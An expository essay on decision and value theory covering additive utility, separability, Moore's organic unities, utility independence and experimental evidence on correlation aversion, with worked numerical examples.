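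The requirement to accept only additive utilities matters a great deal here. Suppose someone cares only about wealth w and height h, both positive, and ranks combinations by the product w · h. The product is not a sum of subvalues, but its logarithm is, since log(w · h) = log w + log h. Both functions rank certain outcomes in the same order. They can rank gambles differently, and the additive one is sure to rank them correctly only if the person's preferences also satisfy additive independence, which means that the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each part, considered separately, the same probabilities.

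The adviser's totals for the person who mainly wants one good day are similar. They represent that person's ranking of the four histories additively, and were wrong only when used as utilities.

### Two parts and double cancellation

When there are only two parts, strong separability requires no more than weak separability, because lists that differ in both places have no places in common. For a sum to represent a two-part ranking, weak separability isn't enough. The ranking must also satisfy double cancellation: if (A1, B1) is at least as good as (A2, B2), and (A2, B3) is at least as good as (A3, B1), then (A1, B3) must be at least as good as (A3, B2).

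We can derive the condition by writing both assumptions as sums and adding them:

V₁(A1) + V₂(B1) ≥ V₁(A2) + V₂(B2)

V₁(A2) + V₂(B3) ≥ V₁(A3) + V₂(B1)

V₁(A2) and V₂(B1) each appear once on both sides of the total, so they cancel, leaving

V₁(A1) + V₂(B3) ≥ V₁(A3) + V₂(B2).

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* prints (A2, B3) instead of (A1, B3) in the conclusion. This appears to be a slip, because some additive preferences violate the printed version.

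For flats, suppose that cutting the rent from £600 to £500 is worth going from 50 to 40 m², and that cutting it from £500 to £400 is worth going from 60 to 50 m². Then cutting it from £600 to £400 should be worth going from 60 to 40 m². The following ranking, where 9 is best, breaks this rule.

| | £400 | £500 | £600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m² | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| 50 m² | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 40 m² | 4 | 3 | 1 |

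For someone choosing a flat, a larger one is always better at the same rent, and a cheaper one is always better at the same size, so their ranking is separable. They would choose 40 m² at £500 over 50 m² at £600, and 50 m² at £400 over 60 m² at £500, but they would also choose 60 m² at £600 over 40 m² at £400. These preferences are coherent, but no fixed subvalues for size and rent can be added to reproduce the ranking.

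### Ignoring part of a world

People often just want to know whether they can leave part of the world out of their deliberations. Separability is enough for this, even if the values of the parts don't add up to the value of the world. Weirich (2015), in *Separability*, starts with baskets of groceries. If cereal is separable from the other groceries, someone choosing between baskets that differ only in their cereal can rank the baskets by comparing the cereals.

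He applies the same idea to whole worlds by dividing each into a past and a future. Suppose that whichever future is better after one past is also better after any other. A person can then choose between options by comparing the futures they lead to, without working out what has already happened. The past is fixed either way, but someone whose preferences lack this structure might need to know what it was. For example, a traveller who dislikes visiting the same place two years running has to remember where they went last year before choosing this year's holiday.

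The eight flats above give another example. Suppose a letting agent offers that flat-hunter a choice between the small beach flat and the large central one, and says that both have the same rent but not how much it is. The flat-hunter can't choose without knowing the rent, but someone with strongly separable preferences could.

Additivity implies that every set of parts is separable from the rest, as Weirich points out, but the converse fails. Ignoring the past requires only that the future be separable from it. A better future may be a large improvement after one past and a small one after another, as long as it is always an improvement.

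On one common definition, a part is separable if its possible contents have the same ranking whatever the other parts are. This ranking comes from the ranking of wholes, so a person would save no effort by using it, because they would have to evaluate whole worlds first. Weirich therefore assumes that the parts have their own ranking and calls a part separable when that ranking agrees with the ranking of wholes.

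Weirich's example of pepper shows that the definitions can give different results. Someone may prefer less pepper to more when they taste it by itself, but prefer two dashes to one on either a carrot salad or a beet salad. Pepper is separable on the common definition because their ranking of amounts is the same for every salad, but not on Weirich's, because the ranking is reversed for pepper alone. A thing's value in isolation can therefore be a poor guide to the value it adds to a whole.

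### Moore's organic unities

The philosopher G. E. Moore made a similar point in *Principia Ethica* (1903) about intrinsic value, the value a thing has in itself and not because of its effects. In the chapter *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, he warns against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. Philosophers call a whole whose value differs from this sum an organic unity.

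Moore's main example is the awareness of something beautiful. He thinks a beautiful object has little value if nobody is aware of it, and that awareness doesn't have much value by itself either, since people are aware of all sorts of worthless things. But he thinks awareness of a beautiful object is very valuable. He also insists that a part has the same value inside a whole as outside it. In his view, someone who says that awareness becomes more valuable when its object is beautiful is crediting the part with the value of the whole.

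Suppose in this example that an unseen plain object is worth 0, an unseen beautiful object and the awareness of a plain one are worth 1 each, and the awareness of a beautiful object is worth 10. Adding the values of the parts gives 2 for the awareness of a beautiful object, which is far too low. But totals of 2, 1, 1 and 0 put the four cases in the same order as 10, 1, 1 and 0. Someone who accepts Moore's verdict must therefore have a way to measure how much better one case is than another, as well as rank them.

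Pleasure taken in another person's pain is a stronger case. Heathwood (2013) sets out the problem in *Organic Unities*. Pleasure is good and suffering is bad. If we add these values, then once a person is suffering, someone else's enjoyment of it makes things better, but most people think it makes things worse.

In *The Ideal*, another chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore considers the objection that we really disapprove of the victim's pain. He replies that if the pain stays the same and the onlooker enjoys it more, the situation gets worse. He also thinks cruelty is just as bad in itself when the pain is imaginary.

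Suppose John thinks he knows how Mary is and is either pleased about it or not. We can give the four possibilities illustrative values.

| | John is pleased | John is not pleased |
|---|---|---|
| Mary is well | 7 | 4 |
| Mary is in pain | −4 | −1 |

John's pleasure adds 3 if Mary is well and subtracts 3 if she is in pain. Whether his pleasure makes the world better or worse therefore depends on her condition, so weak separability fails. No subvalues for Mary's condition and John's pleasure can produce this ranking of worlds, however we measure amounts of value.

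### An added value, or parts that change value

Moore keeps the value of the pleasure fixed and adds a further value that belongs only to the whole. In an example from *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* (Zimmerman, 2015), John's being pleased at Mary's pain has a value of −10. His simply being pleased, which is part of that state, has a value of +5, and no other part has any value. On Moore's account, the further value must be −15, since 5 − 15 = −10.

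We could instead say that the value of pleasure depends on its context. Heathwood notes that Immanuel Kant thought happiness is good only in a person with a good will. Similarly, pleasure might be good when its object is innocent and bad when its object is someone's pain. John's pleasure would then have a value of −10, and we would not need to add a separate value for the whole.

*Two Kinds of Organic Unity* (Hurka 1998) compares these two approaches and finds that they can always agree about the overall value of a situation. Someone who follows Moore can calculate the extra value by subtracting the values that the parts would have elsewhere from the value of the whole. Someone who thinks that parts change in value can add the same amount to the value of one of the parts. In John's case, the −15 is either counted separately or added to the pleasure's +5, making it −10.

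The two approaches can still imply different attitudes. Zimmerman uses the principle that it is fitting to welcome what is good in itself and to regret what is bad in itself. If John's pleasure remains good, as it does on Moore's account, it would be fitting to welcome one aspect of his cruelty. Zimmerman finds nothing in it to welcome, which counts against Moore's account here. Moore's account does better with compassion. Many people think it good that Jane is pained by Mary's pain, but still find it fitting to regret Jane's suffering. The account suits that mixed attitude well because it leaves Jane's pain just as bad while adding the value of her compassion.

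Moore had a more general reason for keeping the values of parts fixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory*, he thought that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties. If so, two pleasures that are intrinsically alike must be equally good, whatever they are about. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy rejects this assumption and holds that a part's value can vary with its surroundings.

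Campbell Brown, in *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* (2007), shows where Moore and Dancy disagree. Value is atomistic if the value of a whole is always the sum of the values of its parts, and a part has the same value wherever it occurs. Brown thinks atomism is absurd. Moore avoids it by rejecting the first claim, and Dancy by rejecting the second. Brown sides with Moore, partly because letting a part's value vary multiplies values unnecessarily.

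Neither approach justifies simply adding the values of the parts. If the value of a part may depend on all the others, we can write any total as a sum, just as we can always write the desirability of two events as the desirability of one plus the conditional desirability of the other. But an adviser who knows what John's pleasure is worth when Mary is well still can't tell what it would be worth when she is in pain.

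### Summing only basic values

Zimmerman also uses malicious pleasure to show how a sum can count the same value twice. Suppose John is pleased at Mary's pain while sitting and smoking a cigar. That state contains a less detailed one, in which he is pleased at her pain while sitting, which in turn contains the state in which he is pleased at her pain. If sitting and smoking are neither good nor bad, each of these three states has a value of −10. But the values of the two less detailed states add up to −20, twice the value of the state that contains them both. Including the sitting and the cigar affects the sum in the same way as the extra lines about the commute.

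Gilbert Harman argued in 1967 that a theory of intrinsic value needs a separate notion of basic intrinsic value. On this view, only basic values go into the sum, and the values of all other states derive from them. Feldman (2000), in *Basic Intrinsic Value*, and Zimmerman took up this notion. On Zimmerman's definition, a state has basic value if it has value and none of its smaller parts does.

Which states are basic depends on what we think is good. Zimmerman describes a simple hedonist who values every pleasure by multiplying its length by its intensity. For this hedonist, John's having a pleasure of length 10 and intensity 5 is basic and has a value of 50. The fact that he is pleased is not specific enough to have a value, and the fact that he is pleased at Mary's pain adds an irrelevant detail. Someone who condemns malicious pleasure will include the object of the pleasure in the basic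 state. John's being pleased at Mary's pain then has a basic value of −10. His being pleased has no value, so the sum contains only the −10, with no +5 to offset it.

The philosopher Noah Lemos objects that we prefer someone's being pleased to someone's being in pain, which suggests that even these bare states have values. Zimmerman replies that anyone who is pleased has some more specific pleasure, and that we prefer being pleased for the sake of the specific pleasures that could make it true. The reply is plausible, but it makes our attitude to the bare state depend on which specific pleasures we have in mind. The preference is then closer to a comparison of desirabilities, which average over the ways something could be true, than to a comparison of subvalues.

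Compassion causes more trouble for this approach. Zimmerman accepts, for the sake of argument, that Jane's pain is bad and that her compassion as a whole is good. If the value of the whole is a sum of basic values, some other part must be good enough to outweigh the pain. He suggests that this part might be Jane's having an appropriate emotion, but admits that he has no argument that its value would be the right size.

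Using basic values prevents double counting, but it doesn't make the sum informative. A hedonist can give a rule that covers every pleasure and use it to calculate the value of a new situation from a few facts. Someone who thinks that the value of everything depends on context may have to treat the whole world as the only basic state. The value of the world is then the sum of its basic values only because there is just one. Harman observed that several theories of intrinsic value may fit the same judgments about what is desirable, and that choosing one would be arbitrary.

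### Parts that could exist on their own

Campbell Brown has also argued that, for some kinds of parts, it makes no difference whether value is additive. He starts with propositions and counts one proposition as part of a second if the second entails the first. "Mary is in pain" is then part of "Mary is in pain and John is pleased". If the value of a conjunction were always the sum of the values of the propositions in it, "X and X" would have twice the value of X. But "X and X" is the same proposition as X, so every proposition would have a value of 0.

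The cause is double counting again. "Mary is in pain" and "John is pleased" have a part in common, because both entail "Mary is in pain or John is pleased". Brown avoids the overlap by requiring only that

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y).

The proposition "not-X or Y" contains whatever "X and Y" adds to X, and it shares no part with X except the tautology, which has value 0.

This requirement does not restrict the values of complete histories. Each of the four histories of John and Mary rules out the other three, so we can treat the denials of those three as its smallest parts. We then need to give the four denials values such that the value of each history is the sum of the values of its three parts. If there are n histories, the value of denying one of them is the total value of all n histories divided by n − 1, minus the value of the history it denies. The total for John and Mary is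 7 + 4 − 1 − 4 = 6, and 6 divided by 3 is 2, so the value of each denial is 2 minus the value of the history it denies.

| History | Value | Value of denying it |
|---|---|---|
| Mary is well, John is pleased | 7 | −5 |
| Mary is well, John is not pleased | 4 | −2 |
| Mary is in pain, John is not pleased | −1 | 3 |
| Mary is in pain, John is pleased | −4 | 6 |

John's malicious pleasure rules out the first three histories in the table, and the values of their denials add up as required, since −5 − 2 + 3 = −4. The other histories work in the same way. We could start from any four values and find values for the denials that add up to them, so neither malicious pleasure nor anything else could be a counterexample to this kind of additivity.

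Brown concludes that additivity is trivial here because the parts can't exist on their own. "Mary is well or John is not pleased" can be true only if something more specific is also true. When we ask whether we want it to be true, we care about how it would come true. Its value of 6 has no independent use and isn't a desirability. If the four histories are equally likely, its desirability on the scale of the table is the average of 7, 4 and −1, which is 10/3.

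Physical parts are different because we can separate them. We can cut a painting in half and hang each half on its own, so each half has a value apart from the whole painting. The claim that the painting's value is the sum of these two values is therefore substantive. It looks false if the painting is good because its halves contrast, since each half may lack any contrast by itself.

Someone could insist that the values of the denials explain the values of the histories. Brown agrees that this would be a significant claim but finds it very implausible, because denials are the least informative propositions and a judgment of value should start from more information.

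The same reasoning applies to events within a world. In the two-day model, "the first day is good" can be true only if GG or GB is the actual history, so it has no value that we could discover by imagining it alone. It still has a subvalue if it adds the same amount to both histories. Brown's kind of additivity allows parts such as "the first day is bad or the second day is good", so it can hold even when a good day has no subvalue.

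### Listing the parts differently

A defender of sums might reply that all these failures arise only because somebody listed the wrong parts. Schwarz offers some support for this. If a person has a basic desire for happiness, we would expect more happiness to be better whenever everything else they care about stays the same. If more happiness sometimes makes things worse, either happiness can't be exactly what they wanted or the list must have left something out. On this view, we can use separability to test whether we have identified a person's basic desires.

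Changing the list works for John and Mary. We can call John's response apt if he is pleased when Mary is well, or not pleased when she is in pain. We then give Mary's being well a subvalue of 4 and her being in pain −4, and give an apt response 3 and any other response 0. The totals are 7, 4, −1 and −4, which are the values of the four histories. The philosopher Graham Oddie has used the same strategy for the Kantian view that a virtuous person's happiness makes things better and a vicious person's happiness makes things worse. A sum can represent this view if we list a person's virtue together with whether they get what they deserve.

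Zimmerman considers other parts that might supply the −15 in his example, including Mary's pain as John imagines it and the relation between John's pleasure and its object. W. D. Ross, who accepted organic unities, denied that the way the elements of a whole go together is another element. Zimmerman thinks this is reasonable for physical objects but less clear for states. If we count the way the elements go together as a part, Moore's added value becomes the value of that part, and the dispute about whether malicious pleasure is an organic unity is largely about what to call a part.

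A new list doesn't always help, though, if it must contain at least two parts that can occur in any combination. Suppose someone thinks that being both virtuous and happy is better than the other three combinations, which are equal in value. However we describe the four cases using two parts with two possibilities each, X1 or X2 and Y1 or Y2, we can call the best case X1 with Y1. X1 with Y2 is as good as X2 with Y2, so X1 and X2 must have the same subvalue. That would make X1 with Y1 only as good as X2 with Y1, but it is better, so no list of this kind gives the right ranking.

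Without such a restriction, we could always make value a sum by changing the list of parts, but only because we could count each complete history as a single part or use Brown's denials. We would then learn nothing about anyone's values from the claim that value is a sum.

Even a successful change of list can remove the practical advantage of having separate parts. We have to know how Mary is to know whether John's response is apt, so we can't evaluate his response while ignoring her condition, as Weirich wanted separability to allow. The person who wants four people to have equal pleasure could add equality to the list as a fifth part, but the first four parts already determine whether the pleasures are equal. We can't change the equality while holding those parts fixed, so Schwarz's test doesn't apply to it. Debreu's theorem doesn't apply either, because it assumes that every combination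 of parts is possible.

Finally, Schwarz's argument about basic desires supports only weak separability. The person ranking the eight flats always prefers more space, the beach and a lower rent, so each of these passes Schwarz's test for a basic desire, and nothing suggests that the list is wrong. But this person gives up the beach for more space only when the rent is high, and a sum of fixed subvalues can't represent that.

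## Why a sum that ranks certain outcomes correctly can misrank gambles

A sum of subvalues can rank someone's certain outcomes correctly and still misrank gambles. The person who mainly wants one good day prefers two good days to one and one to none, and doesn't care which day is the good one. Counting the good days gives GG, GB, BG and BB totals of 2, 1, 1 and 0, which match this ranking. But the person's choices between gambles give the four histories utilities of 10, 8, 8 and 0, and no change of zero and unit turns the totals into these utilities.

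The climber and the person who values every good day equally also rank the four histories in this same order. But all three people differ in how likely GG would have to be, with BB as the only other outcome, for them to give up one sure good day for the gamble.

| Person | GG | GB or BG | BB | Chance of GG must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly wants one good day | 10 | 8 | 0 | 80% |
| Values every good day equally | 10 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
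| Needs two good days for the summit | 10 | 2 | 0 | 20% |

If BB has utility 0 and GG has 10, a single good day can have any utility between 0 and 10 without changing the order of the histories. So the ranking of certain outcomes is compatible with every threshold between 0 and 100%.

More generally, if numbers rank outcomes correctly when there is no risk, any increasing function of those numbers does too. If their averages must also rank lotteries correctly, only the zero and unit can be changed. This person's utilities are an increasing function of the totals, but they rise by 8 for the first good day and by only 2 for the next, so the totals differ from the utilities by more than a change of zero and unit.

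Choosing different subvalues doesn't fix the misranking. The person is indifferent between GB (a good day, then a bad one) and BG, so replacing a bad day with a good one must add the same amount whether it is the first day or the second. Every additive function that fits the person's ranking therefore puts GG twice as far above BB as GB is. Averaging such a function across outcomes ranks a gamble between GG and BB above a certain GB whenever the chance of GG is above 50%.

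Winterfeldt and Fischer (1973), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory*, distinguished two methods that decision analysts use to build such scales. Conjoint measurement compares trade-offs between outcomes that are certain, as when the flat-hunter balanced floor area against rent. The resulting scale ranks those outcomes correctly but may not apply to decisions under risk. The other method starts with preferences among gambles, so analysts can use the resulting scale to calculate expected utilities. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, also treats additive utilities without probabilities separately from additive expected utility.

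Expected utility theory lets us say that two good days are worth twice as much as one and that this person is cautious. Some of the models in Winterfeldt and Fischer's review begin with a scale for certain outcomes and then transform it into a utility function for gambles. But an adviser who accepts this description must still average the transformed numbers, 10, 8, 8 and 0, and can learn the transformation only from the person's attitudes to gambles. Averaging the original totals gives the wrong advice, however well they measure the value of good days.

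### The matched-odds test

Many procedures for rating people and products add up scores for separate features. Fishburn (1965) observed in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* that such procedures rely on an assumption of independence, often without stating it. He defined this assumption, additive independence, as indifference between certain pairs of gambles and proved that it makes a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function additive. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* explains how to test it with even-odds gambles.

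For the two days, we compare these lotteries:

- Matched: an even chance of GG or BB.
- Mixed: an even chance of GB or BG.

In both lotteries, each day has a 50% chance of being good, and they differ only in whether the two days turn out alike. An additive utility function must give them the same expected utility, because each day contributes the same average subvalue to both.

For the person who mainly wants one good day, the matched lottery has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and the mixed lottery has 8. For the climber, the expected utilities are 5 and 2. The person who values every good day equally is indifferent, because both lotteries have an expected utility of 5. Caution about how either day will go can't explain these differences, since the risk on each day is the same in both lotteries.

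Indifference in this test is equivalent to the equation for two days given earlier, u(GG) + u(BB) = u(GB) + u(BG), since each side is twice the expected utility of one of the lotteries. The same idea works when the parts can take many values, such as rents or incomes. Suppose that for any two values x and x′ of one part and any two values y and y′ of the other,

u(x, y) + u(x′, y′) = u(x, y′) + u(x′, y).

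We can prove that u is additive if and only if this equation always holds.

1. If u(x, y) = v₁(x) + v₂(y), both sides equal v₁(x) + v₁(x′) + v₂(y) + v₂(y′), so the equation holds.
2. For the converse, choose any reference values x₀ and y₀, and use them as x′ and y′. Rearranging the equation gives u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + [u(x₀, y) − u(x₀, y₀)].
3. The term u(x, y₀) depends only on x, and the term in square brackets depends only on y. These two terms are the subvalues.

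With three days, we can compare a gamble that gives a 1/3 chance of GGG and a 2/3 chance of BBB with one that gives equal chances of GBB, BGB and BBG. Each day has a 1/3 chance of being good in both gambles. If we are indifferent between them, u(GGG) − u(BBB) equals the sum of the improvements that each good day would make alone. For n parts, we use a chance of 1/n and repeat the comparison for every possible combination.

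Testing one pair of parts while the others stay at a single level can miss an interaction between the two. Suppose a climb needs three good days, with a utility of 10 if all three are good and 0 otherwise. A matched lottery gives an even chance that the first two days are both good or both bad, while a mixed lottery makes exactly one of them good. If the third day is bad, both lotteries have an expected utility of 0. But if the third day is good, the matched lottery has an expected utility of 5 and the mixed lottery still has 0.

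Unlike Debreu's theorem, Fishburn's result doesn't need to assume that utility is continuous or that there are at least three parts, because preferences among lotteries already determine how far apart utilities are. It does require every combination of parts to be possible.

Winterfeldt and Fischer defend additive models as good approximations when more of each attribute is always better. Their accuracy depends on which gambles a person faces. The least-squares additive approximation to 10, 8, 8 and 0 is 11.5, 6.5, 6.5 and 1.5. If the four histories are equally likely, it gives the correct average of 6.5. But it also gives 6.5 to both the matched lottery, which should have 5, and the mixed lottery, which should have 8, so it is least accurate when the days are strongly correlated.

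### Wealth multiplied by height

The earlier example from an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, in which someone ranks combinations of wealth w and height h by their product, shows that a ranking of certain outcomes does not determine a ranking of gambles. Suppose that each quantity is either 1 or 4 in suitable units. The matched lottery gives an even chance of (1, 1) or (4, 4), and the mixed lottery gives an even chance of (1, 4) or (4, 1). The following three utility functions all increase with w · h, so they rank every certain combination in the same order.

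| Utility function | Matched lottery | Mixed lottery | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| w · h | 8.5 | 4 | Matched |
| log(w · h) | log 4 | log 4 | Indifferent |
| −1/(w · h) | −0.53 | −0.25 | Mixed |

With the product, the matched lottery is worth (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5. With the logarithm, which is additive, it is worth (log 1 + log 16)/2 = log 4, the same as either outcome of the mixed lottery.

Two people who always make the same choices between certain outcomes can value the matched lottery very differently. For someone whose utility is w · h, the lottery is as good as a guaranteed combination whose product is 8.5. For someone whose utility is −1/(w · h), it is only as good as a guaranteed combination whose product is about 1.9.

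### Utility independence and the multiplicative form

*Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions* (Keeney, 1973) introduced utility independence, a weaker condition than additive independence. One part of an outcome is utility independent of another if a person's preferences among gambles on it don't depend on the level at which the other part is fixed. Separability requires this only for preferences among outcomes that are certain. For example, suppose someone would gamble with this year's bonus if last year's income was high, but not if it was low. They always prefer a larger bonus, so the bonus may be separable from last year's income, but it isn't utility independent of it.

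When each of two parts is utility independent of the other, we can derive a formula for the utility of both together. Let x₀ and y₀ be the worst levels of the two parts, and x\* and y\* the best. Set u(x₀, y₀) = 0 and u(x\*, y\*) = 1. Let u₁ and u₂ be utility functions for gambles on each part alone, both running from 0 to 1. Let k₁ = u(x\*, y₀) and k₂ = u(x₀, y\*), the utilities of having one part at its best and the other at its worst.

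1. Gambles on x have the same ranking at every y, so for a fixed y, u(x, y) can differ from u₁(x) only in its zero and unit. Therefore u(x, y) = u(x₀, y) + [u(x\*, y) − u(x₀, y)] · u₁(x).
2. By the same reasoning for gambles on y, u(x₀, y) = k₂u₂(y) and u(x\*, y) = k₁ + (1 − k₁)u₂(y).
3. Substituting these into the first equation gives u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂.

Decision analysts usually write the last coefficient as k · k₁ · k₂, so the formula becomes

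u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k · k₁ · k₂ · u₁u₂.

The final term is an interaction, and utility is additive exactly when that term is zero. The matched lottery between the best and worst levels has an expected utility of 1/2, and the mixed lottery has (k₁ + k₂)/2. The person therefore prefers the matched lottery if the interaction is positive and the mixed lottery if it is negative.

For the person who mainly wants one good day, we divide the utilities by 10 to put them on this scale. Then k₁ = k₂ = 0.8, and the interaction, which the adviser in effect left out, is 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6. Including it gives two good days a utility of 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 1, as it should.

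The formula fits the two-day example automatically, because with only good and bad days, a gamble on one day is just a chance of a good day, and this person always wants a higher chance. Wealth and height can take intermediate values, so they do test it. If utility is w · h and both run from 1 to 4, the formula has k₁ = k₂ = 0.2 and an interaction of 0.6. For w = 2 and h = 3, u₁ is 1/3 and u₂ is 2/3, so the formula gives 0.2/3 + 0.4/3 + 0.6 × 2/9 = 1/3. Rescaling the product directly also gives (6 − 1)/15 = 1/3.

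When k isn't zero, we can rewrite the formula as a product:

1 + ku = (1 + k · k₁ · u₁)(1 + k · k₂ · u₂).

In the two-day example, k is −0.6/0.64, or −0.9375, and each good day multiplies 1 + ku by 1/4. On the original scale, utility has a ceiling of 10⅔. BB is 10⅔ below this ceiling. One good day reduces the gap to 2⅔, and two good days reduce it to ⅔.

The multiplicative form extends to many parts if every group of parts is utility independent of the rest. With ten days, it requires twelve numbers, one more than an additive function, so allowing this kind of interaction adds little work.

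If a sum already ranks certain outcomes correctly, one question about a gamble may be enough to determine the utility function. Suppose that a sum V of at least three parts ranks certain outcomes under Debreu's conditions, and that one part is utility independent of the others. Changing the other parts adds a constant to V, so the person must rank gambles over V the same way after a constant is added to every outcome. Only linear and exponential utility functions have this property. Apart from the choice of zero and unit, utility must therefore be V, e^(cV) or −e^(−cV), for some positive c. The three functions for wealth and height have these forms, with V = log w + log h and c = 1. A single matched-odds comparison shows which form a person's utility has, and the certain outcome that the person considers as good as the matched lottery determines c.

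Utility independence can also support additivity when utility is unbounded. Fishburn and Keeney (1975), in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, proved that a utility function of these or related forms that is unbounded both above and below must either be additive or reverse the person's preferences over some part. In the product formula for two parts, if u is unbounded in both directions, 1 + ku must be positive for some outcomes and negative for others, so one of the two factors must change sign. Where that factor is negative, improving the other part makes the whole worse. An agent who always wants more of each part can avoid this reversal by having additive utility or by limiting how good or how bad things can be, as with the ceiling of 10⅔.

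### Correlation aversion

Economists call someone who prefers the mixed lottery correlation averse, because they would rather not have good outcomes paired with good ones and bad with bad. Richard (1975), in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, defined this attitude as a new type of risk aversion, which exists only when utility depends on more than one attribute. He compared three separable forms of utility and showed that only the "negative multiplicative form", in which the interaction is negative, produces this aversion. *A Note on Multivariate Risk and Separable Utility Functions* reports that his results extend to much more general utility functions.

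A correlation-averse person gains less from an improvement in one part when the other part is already good. This differs from caution about a single part, because someone might refuse every fair bet on this year's income and still not care whether good years tend to come together.

The most common economic model of decisions over time assumes that people don't care how outcomes in different periods are correlated. It calculates a utility for each period, discounts the later ones and adds them up. A single curve therefore represents both a person's dislike of risk and their dislike of uneven spending over time. How readily they would move spending between years when everything is certain then implies how they should gamble, although the two attitudes need not go together.

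In *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Stanca (2023) analyses recursive preferences, a more flexible class of models in which people can be averse to risks that persist over time. Stanca argues that this aversion, called correlation aversion, drives many of the results economists obtain from these models about asset prices, climate policy and taxation.

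### Experiments with petrol, beef and money

Early experiments gave mixed results. In 1980, Detlof von Winterfeldt offered 18 people lotteries over petrol and minced beef. For example, they compared a coin flip for either both 16 gallons of petrol and 10 pounds of beef or nothing with a coin flip for either the petrol alone or the beef alone. All but two clearly showed aversion to correlation. Two other studies from the 1980s used hypothetical rewards, and only one of them found that people were neutral towards correlation.

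*Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) describes these studies and reports a new, much larger one. In 2009, 413 people representative of the adult population of Denmark each made 40 real-money choices between two lotteries that paid out on two dates. In each pair, one lottery gave one large payment and one small one, while the other gave either two large payments or two small ones. Across the pairs, the chance of two large payments rose from 10% to 100%.

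Participants also made choices that showed how they felt about risks on a single date and about waiting for money. The researchers used all the choices to estimate a parameter η, which is zero if the discounted utilities of the two payments simply add up and positive if people are averse to correlation. They estimated η at 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.40), so they rejected additivity. They also estimated that women and younger people were more correlation averse.

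If we ignore discounting, someone with the average estimates would trade one large and one small payment for a gamble that gives either two large payments or two small ones only if the chance of the large ones were above about 55% to 59%, depending on the amounts. With additive utility, the threshold would be 50%. The average Dane was therefore much closer to additivity than the person in the two-day example who mainly wants one good day and has a threshold of 80%.

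The result depends on assumptions about the shapes of people's utility functions. In *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, Rohde and Yu (2022) used a more direct method with 256 students in Rotterdam. The students valued lotteries that paid either €5 or €10 on each of two dates, with even odds on each date. Depending on the lottery, the two payments always matched, always differed or were independent. Students chose between each lottery and each of 20 immediate payments, from €1 to €20. The amount at which they switched to the immediate payment showed what the lottery was worth to them. The researchers randomly selected one decision to pay out for real.

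The table shows average differences in value as percentages of the value of the independent lottery.

| Payment dates | Independent minus matching | Differing minus independent | Differing minus matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today and in 4 weeks | −0.7% | 6.3% | 5.6% |
| In 1 and 5 weeks | −2.1% | 9.1% | 6.9% |
| In 1 and 24 weeks | 0.8% | 7.1% | 8.0% |

On average, students preferred differing payments to matching ones (p < 0.001 for all three pairs of dates). But when Rohde and Yu classified students by their answers across the three pairs, 34% to 38% were neutral about correlation and 12% to 17% preferred matching payments.

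Many students' answers were also hard to reconcile with any utility function over pairs of payments. Independent payments give each of the four possible pairs a chance of 1/4, as would tossing a fair coin to choose between the matching and the differing lottery. The independent lottery's expected utility must therefore be halfway between those of the other two. In the two-day example, independent days with even odds have an expected utility of 6.5, halfway between 5 and 8. An expected utility maximiser who prefers differing to independent payments should therefore also prefer independent to matching ones. Yet for each pair of dates, between 58% and 68% of students had different attitudes in these two comparisons.

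Random error probably accounts for some of these violations. If a student accidentally overvalues the independent lottery, they will seem more averse to matching payments and less keen on differing ones. Switching one row later on the list also changes a lottery's value by about €1, roughly the size of the average effect.

Real violations of expected utility would make the matched-odds results harder to interpret. Suppose someone has additive utilities of 16, 8, 8 and 0 for the two days but gives an even chance of the better outcome a weight of only 0.4. They will value the matched lottery at 0.4 × 16 = 6.4 and the mixed lottery at 8, so they will prefer the mixed lottery even though their utilities are additive. Andersen and colleagues checked for this by allowing for uneven probability weights, and their estimate of η rose to 0.47. They estimated that people gave an even chance of the better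 outcome a weight of about 0.56, which by itself would make people prefer the matched lottery.

Both experiments used money, which people can save. Someone who saves may care mainly about the total. Two payments that differ guarantee a total of €15, while two that match give a total of either €10 or €20. A cautious person could prefer the guaranteed total even if the value of their life were a sum of what they enjoyed each day. The experiments are therefore better evidence against additive utility for payments than against additive utility for good and bad days. Rohde and Yu found similar results when the second payment came 23 weeks after the first and took this as a sign that saving wasn't a problem, but people can save for that long too.

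Rohde and Yu also tested whether the way they described a lottery affected correlation aversion. For half the students, they described each date's chances separately and then explained how the payments were related. For the other half, they listed the possible pairs of payments. They expected less correlation aversion with separate descriptions but found no clear difference. A student who valued each date's payment separately and then combined the values would have been indifferent among all three lotteries, because in every lottery each date had an even chance of paying €5 or €10.

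## How valuing events one at a time leads to dominated choices

Money makes it easy to test whether the values of separate events add up. If someone can save the payments, they combine into a single total, and we can compare the value of that total with the sum of the payments' separate values.

### Why adding requires a linear scale

Suppose an agent receives two payments, x and y, in the same history. If the agent scores the history as v(x) + v(y) but cares only about the total, x + y, then v must be linear.

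1. A history with payments x and y has the same total as one with payments x + y and 0. The agent must give them equal scores, so v(x) + v(y) = v(x + y) + v(0).
2. Let g(x) = v(x) − v(0), the amount that a payment adds to the score. The equation then becomes g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y).
3. Two payments of x therefore add twice as much as one, and n payments add n times as much. It follows that g(q) = q · g(1) for every fraction q.
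4. Every amount of money lies between fractions that are as close to it as we like. If more money is never worse, g can't jump between them, so v(x) = v(0) + cx for some constant c.

Using a different scale for each payment wouldn't help. Histories with payments (x, 0) and (0, x) have the same total, so the two scales must rise by the same amounts.

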